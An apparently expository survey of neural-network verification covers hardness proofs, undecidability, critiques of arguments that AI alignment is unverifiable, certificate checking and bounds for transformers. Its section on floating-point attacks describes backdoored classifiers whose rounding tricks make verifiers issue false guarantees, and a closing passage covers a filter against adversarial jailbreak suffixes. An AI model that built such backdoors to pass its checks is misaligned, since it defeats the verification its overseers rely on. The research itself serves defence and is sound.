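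The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear specification. In the 2017 Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as evidence. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument, because a counterexample is a list of real numbers and Katz and colleagues had not shown that it can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active and inactive neurons as evidence, since linear programming can check a pattern in polynomial time. It follows that a short counterexample exists whenever there is any, and that verification takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

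A counterexample is a short proof that a property fails, but nobody knows a comparably short proof for every property that holds. Bollig classes the task of proving that no counterexample exists as coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

The other half of the proof converts a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about networks. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three terms with "or". A term is a variable or its negation. The problem is whether any choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. Here is a small example:

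(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" has the value 1 − a. Each clause becomes one ReLU, whose input is 1 minus the values of the clause's three terms:

- "a or b or c" becomes ReLU(1 − a − b − c).
- "not a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(a − b + c − 1).
- "not a or not b or c" becomes ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

When all inputs are 0 or 1, each of these neurons outputs 0 if its clause holds and 1 if it fails. For example, the second clause fails when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, so its neuron outputs ReLU(1 − 0 + 1 − 1) = 1.

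But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. At a = b = c = 1/2, all three clause neurons output 0, and the same trick would "satisfy" every 3-SAT formula, including those with no solution. The network therefore needs a term for each variable that penalises values in between:

T(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. On the interval from 0 to 1 it is zero only at the two ends. The complete network has one hidden layer of nine ReLUs and computes

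y = T(a) + T(b) + T(c) + ReLU(1 − a − b − c) + ReLU(a − b + c − 1) + ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

None of the six terms can be negative, so y = 0 requires every term to be zero. That happens exactly when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The input (0, 1, 0) gives y = 0, so the formula has a solution. The input (1, 0, 1) gives y = 1, and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) gives y = 1.5.

A verifier that can decide whether y is always positive on this cube can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. The same construction quickly converts any formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLUs. A polynomial-time verifier would therefore make it possible to solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

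Tolerating small errors doesn't make the problem easier. If a formula has no solution, then for any input in the cube, some clause fails at the nearest corner. If s is the sum of T over that clause's three variables, the clause's neuron outputs at least 1 − s, so y is at least s + (1 − s) = 1. The minimum output is therefore 0 for a formula with a solution and at least 1 for a formula without one, so a verifier that estimated the minimum to within 0.4 would still solve 3-SAT.

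The original proof had an error in its penalty term. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, assuming that the result stays between 0 and ε only when x is close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the result never exceeds ε on the interval, so the term excludes no values of x there. Katz and colleagues fixed this in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange give their own repair, which has nearly the same form as T. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value.

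### What the hardness result rules out

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every verifier that is always correct must take more than polynomial time on some sequence of networks, but those may be networks that nobody would train. Some 3-SAT formulas are easy to solve, so verifiers can do well even on networks that encode logical formulas, as α,β-CROWN did in the competition.

The claim also rests on P ≠ NP, which most complexity theorists believe but which remained an assumption in work published in 2026. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) has to assume a weaker statement, that P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A proof that P ≠ NP would also establish this weaker statement. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time verifier exists,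 though it might still be too slow to use.

### Sigmoid and similar activations

Linear real arithmetic can't describe a sigmoid neuron, because its activation σ(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z) uses the exponential function. In the 1950s Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential. Bollig still listed the question as open in 2026.

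*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that Tarski's question is equivalent to one about verifying networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid σ, tanh, and the less common NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). An algorithm for Tarski's problem could verify all such networks because their activation functions can be written using exponentials. For example, a = σ(z) is equivalent to a(1 + e^z) = e^z.

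The opposite direction takes more ingenuity, since it has to build the exponential out of neurons. A specification can fix a neuron's output and ask about its input, which makes the inverses of sigmoid and tanh available. For r between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(r) = ln r − ln(1 − r)

2 tanh⁻¹(r) = ln(1 + r) − ln(1 − r)

NLReLU(r) = ln(1 + r).

The first minus the second plus the third equals ln r. Inverting the logarithm gives the exponential, and the two together give multiplication, because xy = e^(ln x + ln y) for positive x and y. This construction uses several activation functions, so it doesn't establish that networks with only sigmoids are equally hard.

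The open question probably matters little in practice when the inputs are bounded. If a network's largest output is strictly below the limit, a verifier that splits the inputs into ever smaller boxes will eventually prove it. If the largest output is strictly above, a fine enough search will find a counterexample. A program that does both can run forever only if the largest output exactly equals the limit. Isac and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-complete again once a small error tolerance is allowed.

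### Networks that read sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each item. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether some input sequence, of any length, produces an output of at least 1/2.

The proof relies on storing an unlimited string of digits in a single number. When the network reads a binary digit u, it replaces the stored number p with p/2 + u/2. Starting from 0, the digits 1, 0, 1 produce 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. Post's correspondence problem involves a set of dominoes, each with one binary string on its top half and another on its bottom half. The problem is to decide whether copies of these dominoes can form a row in which the top and bottom spell the same string, and no algorithm solves it for every set. A recurrent network can treat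 each input symbol as a domino, store the top string as p and the bottom string as q, and compute r = (p + 1 − q)/2, which equals 1/2 exactly when the strings match. Since r(1 − r) reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at r = 1/2, the same construction also works for questions about whether an output is at least a given value, rather than exactly equal to it.

Both unlimited length and exact arithmetic are essential here. A standard 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53 significant binary digits, so a real network would soon fail to distinguish different strings. If the sequences have at most T items, T copies of a ReLU network's recurrent layer form an ordinary feedforward network, and the earlier methods apply. The question is also decidable if each hidden neuron can output only 0 or 1, because the hidden state then has finitely many values.

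Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, combine information at each position from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines the problem of deciding whether an encoder, the part of a transformer that reads the input, accepts at least one input. The problem is undecidable for a class of encoders that attend only to the highest-scoring positions and can score positions in sufficiently complicated ways. It stays undecidable even if the numbers have only about log n bits for an input of length n. With a limit on the input length, the problem is decidable for every class of encoder, and for one practically motivated class with fixed-width numbers, it is decidable even without that limit. The known algorithm for that class takes nondeterministic exponential time, so even checking a correct guess may take exponentially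 long.

Any network that runs on a digital computer with inputs of limited size has finitely many possible inputs. This includes deployed language models, which have a maximum input length and store numbers in a fixed number of bits. If the network is deterministic, an algorithm could in principle run every input and inspect the outputs. Verification of such systems is therefore limited by the amount of computation required, not by undecidability. A network with two 8-bit inputs has only 65,536 cases, which a laptop can check quickly. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has about 10^1888 possible values, and a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470.

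### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs. Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 with what is now called Rice's theorem. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

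The proof turns a property checker into a halting checker. Suppose a program q has the property and a program that never stops lacks it. To find out whether program M halts on input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and then does whatever q does. If M halts, the new program behaves like q, so it has the property. If M doesn't halt, the new program never stops either, so it lacks the property. A perfect property checker, run on the new program, would therefore show whether M halts. If the program that never stops does have the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

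Rice's theorem covers questions about a program's behaviour, not questions about its code, such as how many neurons a network has. It rules out only a single procedure that handles every program. It doesn't apply to the class of feedforward ReLU networks, because its proof uses programs that run an arbitrary program to completion before they answer, and no feedforward network can do that. For one fixed network on a finite set of inputs, checking every input settles any question about its behaviour.

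Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular general-purpose programs, and engineers have proved compilers and operating-system kernels correct. It also allows a sound verifier that handles all programs but sometimes answers "unknown". A language model that writes and runs its own code with unlimited storage comes closer to the theorem's setting than the model alone. For such systems, the theorem rules out a verifier that always gives a correct yes or no, but a developer could still design a particular system so that a proof is possible.

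### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Two papers from 2026 draw much stronger conclusions about AI safety from theorems of this kind. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes the input and output of a single interaction with an AI system, together with a safety policy, as one binary string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so it is low for a million repetitions of "01" and almost certainly high for the results of a million coin tosses.

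By Hasan's theorem, a sound formal theory whose proofs a program can list proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" when n is sufficiently large. Suppose it did prove one. A short program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first that establishes such a statement, and print its x. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log n digits to specify n, so it would be a description of x much shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n. This is essentially a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, with P(x) added.

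Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least a fixed fraction of all strings of length m are compliant interactions. Some compliant interactions must then have high complexity. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity.

This conclusion doesn't follow. The theory can't prove K(x) > n, but certifying compliance requires proving only P(x). Suppose the policy requires the first output bit to be 0. About half of all interactions comply, so the assumption holds, and compliant interactions can be arbitrarily complex. A verifier can still certify each one by reading that bit. It can also certify compliance with any other policy that a program can check, such as a minimum distance between two recorded positions.

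Deployed systems may well satisfy Hasan's assumptions, since camera images contain a lot of random noise. But proving that a car kept its distance doesn't require proving that an image is complex. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but this wouldn't help if his conclusion were right, because he already defines verification as the existence of a proof in a fixed theory.

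### An argument from Rice and Trakhtenbrot

Gumbau Mezquita treats an artificial general intelligence as an arbitrary Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. An alignment property is any behaviour that some such machines have and others lack. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is aligned. This is correct, but it rules out a verifier for all possible machines, while a developer has to verify only one system or a family of similar ones.

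He anticipates the objection that real computers are finite and answers it with a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and a first-order sentence is a statement about such objects that uses "for all" and "there exists". The theorem is that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof again uses halting. For each Turing machine, there is a sentence that describes a complete run as a grid of times and memory cells, and some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts.

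Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying safety across all possible finite hardware is undecidable, but accepts that it is decidable for any fixed finite structure, such as a deployed network. Even a guarantee for every memory size can sometimes be proved. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all sentences, but people often prove a particular statement for every size by induction, for example that a sorting program works on lists of any length.

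For fixed finite systems, he argues instead from computational complexity. Some specifications in an expressive logic are PSPACE-hard to check, so if P ≠ PSPACE, no verifier can be sound and complete and run in polynomial time on all of them. Verifiers for ReLU networks already face this kind of limit because their problem is NP-complete. His conclusion that no method can take less than exponential time is too strong, since P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial time.

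His most original result concerns systems that modify themselves. It assumes that a computable rule turns each program into its successor, and that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour. It also assumes that the program that never answers counts as unsafe and remains so, and that at least one safe program becomes unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status stays the same after the change. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others don't.

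From this he infers that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even if the program itself is already known to be safe. His own example contradicts the inference. In that example, "safe" means that a program produces an output for every input, and the rule keeps the program's output for input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The theorem is true in this example only because it also covers programs whose present safety is unknown.

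The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose "safe" means that a program outputs 1 on input 0, and its successor first runs the old program on input 1 and continues only if that run halts. A safe program then has a safe successor exactly when the old program halts on input 1, and no algorithm can decide that for every safe program.

Ordinary training doesn't meet the assumption about equal behaviour, because two networks that behave identically can behave differently after the same training step. For example, two tiny networks can both multiply their input by 4, one with weights 2 and 2 in sequence and the other with weights 1 and 4. If the training error rises by 1 for each unit increase in the product of the weights, one step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 changes the first pair to 1.8 and 1.8, and the second to 0.6 and 3.9. The networks then multiply their inputs by 3.24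 and 2.34.

If an update rule is computable, a developer can also apply it to a copy of the network and verify the new network before deploying it, rather than predict the outcome from the old network alone. This check is decidable when both versions are ReLU networks and the specification is linear. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar arrangement in which the system stops after each change until it passes a new check, which causes delay. A different difficulty, involving the theorems of Gödel and Löb, arises when the system itself has to trust the proof about its successor.

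He also argues that any verifier that finishes must leave some behaviour unchecked, so a system could behave well only on the inputs it checks. This is a sound objection to testing, but his definition limits a verifier to the system's outputs on a finite set of inputs. Verifiers for ReLU networks also use the weights, so they can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

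## Rounding errors, faulty verifiers and checkable certificates

Most verifiers prove theorems about a network that computes with real numbers. The network that runs on a computer uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A property proved for the real-number network can therefore fail in the floating-point one. The proof itself may also be wrong, because the verifier is a complicated program that usually rounds its own calculations.

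### Sums that depend on their order

The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2^24, which is 16,777,216, it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. As a result,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

In 64-bit arithmetic both sums equal 1, but the same discrepancy appears at 2^53. A neuron's input is also a sum, often with thousands of terms. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. On parallel hardware, it can change between runs.

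In real arithmetic, the maximum network's output is provably always at least x1, but rounding can break this property. Suppose x1 = 0.00000001 and x2 = −1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x1 − x2 rounds to 1. The other two activations are 0 and 1, so the output is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, slightly less than x1. An error this small matters only if the network is already very close to violating the property, or if someone has designed it to magnify the error.

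### Attacks on verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit these errors. They found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims, and built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Their counterexamples were close to synthetic inputs rather than original test images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later demonstrated false guarantees for unaltered test images.

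A verifier can allow for its own rounding and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could produce. To test verifiers for practical soundness, they hid backdoors in a digit classifier. Each backdoor uses a neuron that adds constants, and the network gives wrong answers if rounding changes the sum in a particular way. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten.

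Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of operations. The neuron in that last backdoor adds 512 ones, then adds 2^53 and subtracts it. Calculating from left to right gives 512, but if 2^53 comes first, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the eight hardware and software setups they tested used an order that triggers this backdoor. They argue that a verifier should find it anyway, because listing every order a complex system might use is very hard.

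They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, and expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed order. But a verifier can use a bound on the rounding error instead of the exact extreme. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding (2^−53 in 64-bit arithmetic). For the neuron above, this gives an error of up to about 1,026, so the range includes 0. The verifier would still have to know the deployed system's precision to compute this bound.

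### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

The backdoored networks were built to deceive, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examines ordinary ones, using a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the top score and another score can change as the input moves. If the gap is 3 and L is 5, moving the input by 0.3 can shrink the gap by at most 1.5, so the answer can't change.

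On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false guarantees only for tiny distances, between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. A search over ordinary digital images found none at the distances people normally certify for these networks, which range from 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then tampered with the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the change makes almost no difference. In floating point, the large numbers produce large rounding errors, which remain after the cancellation. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. The same change to a photograph classifier produced 370 false guarantees, or 7.9% of those issued. Rounding therefore looks like a security problem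 when a network comes from an untrusted source, and a minor problem otherwise.

Murray's remedy requires the gap to exceed the sum of L times the distance and a bound on the rounding error. This bound must hold for every input within that distance. The new certifier takes milliseconds per image and rejects every guarantee that the counterexamples refuted.

Another approach analyses the network as program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 such problems. In the basic setup, ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 problems, while CBMC solved 371 and got 121 wrong.

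### Wrong verdicts in the 2025 competition

The organisers of the annual verification competition check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. In 2025 they found, for the first time, counterexamples that broke the specification on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore report a second set of results, in which a counterexample counts if it comes within 0.000001 of breaking the specification. The table gives the number of incorrect results in the regular track, including claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample.

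| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance raised the counts of incorrect results because it allowed more counterexamples, which contradicted tools that had reported the property as proved. For example, NeuralSAT had 12 more incorrect results and 12 fewer accepted proofs.

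Most of these results don't reveal a bug. SobolBox, which accounts for 437 of the 495 in the second column, was not designed to be sound, and some of NNV's 19 may come from its probabilistic method. The tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. The maximum network's output never exceeds 1 when its inputs lie between 0 and 1, but it equals 1 at (1, 1), which is close enough to count as a violation under the second rule. The seven strict errors by CORA and NeuralSAT are more likely to reflect real faults.

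The counts could also be too low, because when nobody knows the right answer, a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks avoid this problem. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks, half with a solution and half without. Every problem in SoundnessBench has a planted counterexample that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so any claimed proof is wrong. The 2025 organisers still judged tools by the counterexamples that other tools produced, but planned to look into using known answers in later years.

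### What a certificate contains

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but confirming a proof requires a certificate. The verifier Marabou can produce one as a tree that follows its search. Each branching point records a split on one ReLU, and each leaf contains a list of numbers showing that the case is impossible.

The claim that the maximum network's output y stays below 1.2, for inputs between 0 and 1, has a very small certificate. A counterexample would need y ≥ 1.2 and would have to satisfy three equations:

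x1 − x2 − z = 0

z + t − a = 0

a + x2 − y = 0.

Here z is the first neuron's input, a is its activation, and t is the amount by which ReLU raises z. The other two neurons together contribute x2. The tree has one split and two leaves:

- If the neuron is active, t = 0. The leaf contains the numbers 1, 1, 1. Multiplying each equation by its number and adding the results gives x1 + t − y = 0. But the left side is at most 1 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it can't be zero.
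- If the neuron is inactive, a = 0. The leaf contains 0, 0, 1, which leaves only the third equation. Its left side is at most 0 + 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so this case is impossible too.

The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding the list can take a long computation, but checking it takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison. The checker also confirms that the two branches of every split cover both states of the neuron. Larger certificates also include lemmas, tighter bounds that the verifier derived during its search, each with its own list of numbers.

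### The size of certificates

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), certificates for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks contained 302,021 lists on average and took 66 seconds to check. Many of the lemmas were unnecessary, so the researchers wrote a program that traces each contradiction backwards and deletes every lemma the contradiction doesn't use. The program also removes lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. In the small example, the contradiction at each leaf has 0.2 to spare, so it would still hold with a slightly looser bound. These deletions reduced the average certificate to 52,890 lists and the checking time to 8 seconds, but added about 11% to the verification time.

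The original version of Marabou also ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. Deleting only the unused lemmas prevented this entirely, but 29 problems then reached the five-hour time limit. Leading verifiers that produce no certificates solve all these problems much faster, though on more powerful hardware. One ACAS Xu problem either ran out of memory or produced a certificate that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect that numerical instability in the verifier caused this.

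Abstraction might make certificates smaller. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a certificate with two parts. One proves the property for a smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original. The tool CORA shrinks a network by removing neurons with similar ranges and adding their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval. If a removed neuron's activation lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and its outgoing weight is 2, the next neuron receives an interval from 0.8 to 1 in its place. Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress and have not yet measured how much smaller it makes certificates.

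### Checkers verified in a proof assistant

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could also accept a bad proof. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved that whenever the new checker accepts a leaf, that leaf's linear constraints have no solution. They also proved that the ReLU splits cover every case and that Marabou's eight rules for deducing bounds are valid. They left combining these results into one theorem about the whole checker for future work.

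The extra assurance makes checking much slower. On 90 problems from a robot-navigation network, the original checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra version about 106 seconds. *PICID* (2025) mentions only one formally verified checker for network proofs and describes it as limited to small networks. The PICID tool writes certificates in Alethe, a standard format for logical proofs, so that established checkers can read them.

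Work in 2026 brought more of the process into proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks inside the proof assistant Lean, so the theorem and the code that runs the network refer to the same object. It includes an interval-bound method proved sound, and can check bounds from elsewhere by recomputing them in Lean. Murray proved the rounding-error theory in another assistant, Rocq. Proving everything inside an assistant is still impractical for large networks. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, reports that the largest network anyone had verified this way had a few hundred neurons.

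### The regress of verifiers

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that a proof is only as trustworthy as the verifier that checked it. That verifier needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it, without end. A verifier that checks itself doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty one might wrongly confirm that it is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can increase the probability that a proof is correct but can't make it certain.

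This is true of all mathematics, so it gives no special reason to distrust proofs about networks. A simple checker can still reduce the doubt. A verifier like Marabou is a large program full of optimisations, while its checker is a small one that mostly adds and compares numbers. Many people can inspect the checker, and the same inspection covers every certificate it checks. Others can also write a second checker. If each checker accepts one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million.

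Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq checks each step regardless of who wrote it, so Murray could concentrate on auditing the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, where trust was still needed.

Extra checkers don't catch errors they all share, which can arise when they run on the same faulty hardware or start from the same wrong description of the network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence.

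Existing systems also leave different parts unverified. Murray's theorems cover the floating-point network, but they assume some standard facts about matrices as axioms, and the program that issues the guarantees is unverified Python. The core of the Imandra checker is verified, but its certificates apply to the real-number network, so they don't cover rounding when the network runs.

People also have to trust the specification. Daggitt and colleagues describe a network that steers a car in a crosswind. The network receives the car's position rescaled from a range of −4 to 4 metres to a range of 0 to 1, so "within 3.25 metres of the centre" becomes "between 0.09375 and 0.90625". An engineer who made a mistake in this conversion could get a valid certificate for the wrong range. Their language, Vehicle, does the conversion automatically, so people have to trust its compiler instead. They used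 it to help prove that the car stays on the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Only measurements can establish whether real wind and a real sensor stay within those limits.

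## What can be guaranteed about transformers and language models

Verifiers work best on networks built from fixed linear layers and ReLUs. *Attention*, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions, is harder to bound than a ReLU, and deployed language models are far larger than any transformer with a proved worst-case property. Researchers therefore offer other guarantees for these language models, about a filter around the model, the probability of a failure, or the model's actions.

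### Products of activations

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector. From each token's vector, an attention layer computes three more, called a query, a key and a value. To score token j for token i, it multiplies i's query by j's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores s1, ..., sK into weights:

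aj = e^sj / (e^s1 + ... + e^sK).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 0 and ln 3 give weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The layer's output for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

An ordinary layer multiplies activations by fixed numbers, so a linear bound stays linear. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a product qk of two varying quantities. The graph of this product is a saddle, which curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, two planes bound it from above:

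qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1. The first plane gives 3 there and the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two values are swapped. An earlier method always used the same plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both by taking the smaller value at each point. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so they can write the combined bound with a ReLU and apply existing ReLU relaxations. Their bounds were more precise on most of 1,400 robustness problems from ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text.

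Some error remains even with both planes. At q = k = 0, each plane gives 1, but the product is 0. Halving both ranges cuts this worst error to a quarter, but no finite number of splits eliminates the error. A ReLU, by contrast, becomes exactly linear after one split. Attention also contains a second product, between the softmax weights and the values, which both vary.

### An exact bound for softmax

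Each softmax weight depends on every score, so a verifier loses precision if it bounds the weights separately. Suppose three tokens have scores that can each lie anywhere between 0 and ln 2, so that each exponential lies between 1 and 2. The output is the second weight plus twice the third, and the goal is to find its lowest possible value. Each weight can be as low as 1/5, which gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 improves this to 0.7, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But no scores in the allowed range produce those weights, and the true minimum is 0.75.

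Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute this minimum exactly. If c1, ..., cK are the numbers that multiply the weights, and yj is the exponential of score j, the quantity to minimise is

(c1y1 + ... + cKyK) / (y1 + ... + yK).

When only one yj varies, this fraction either never rises or never falls over the whole range, so it is smallest at one end. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at its highest or lowest value. That leaves 2^K combinations, but most can be ruled out. Raising yj pulls the average towards cj, so at the minimum, scores are high where cj is below the average and low where it is above. Once the program has sorted the tokens by cj, it only has to try each point where the scores could switch from high to low. In the example, the four possible switching points give 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1. For 128 tokens there are 129 candidates instead of about 3 × 10^38.

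Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better using only the separate score ranges and the numbers cj. Those ranges can still be misleading because they omit how the scores change together. For example, adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, but separate ranges that allow this shift also allow one score to rise while the others fall, which would change the weights.

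They added the method to CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. The classifiers had to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones when every pixel could change by up to 0.03. With 16 patches, ordinary CROWN proved robustness for 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and the new version did so for 77.8%. With 49 patches, the figures were 46.5% and 92.5%. On small attention blocks, the method took less than a tenth of a second per problem. In one comparison, it proved 62.5% of cases, while a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of ten minutes per problem proved 50%.

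The gains were smaller on harder tasks. With all ten digits and a shift of 0.02, the proved share rose from 3.3% to 12.9%. For a complete transformer block classifying pictures of clothing, it rose from 5.6% to 14.0% of test images, although the model labelled 70.8% correctly. On artificial problems with 32 or more tokens, neither the new method nor the baseline proved anything. All the models had a single block, whereas language models stack dozens of blocks and read thousands of tokens.

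### The largest transformers

The largest transformers with results of this kind appear to be the small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse both in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. One property they check is that a given part of an attention layer keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when the input vectors change slightly.

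The method's bounds for the first layer of GPT-2 small are fully proved. Deeper in the network, the method replaces the stack of layers with a linear approximation and needs a limit on its error. A formula gives a guaranteed limit, but the published results use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor. A search for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and perturbation size, 150 of them on GPT-2, found none, which is good evidence but not a proof. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of cases, at about 45 minutes per sample, while a search for counterexamples showed that at most 90.9% could be certified.

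The allowed changes are also tiny. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 cover 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certified region therefore contains only the original text, so the result does not cover even a one-word change to the prompt.

The openly released Llama 3.1 language models include one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. The larger of these has more than 1,100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium. Companies seldom publish the sizes of their closed models.

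### Filters and run-time checks

Some guarantees hold for a model of any size because they do not depend on its weights. Rezazadeh and Davoodi mention Erase-and-Check, a 2024 method that puts a filter in front of the model. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The system runs the filter on the whole prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by deleting the last token, the last two, and so on, and refuses to answer if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 texts is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through. This proof does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, and the filter may fail to recognise the original request as harmful.

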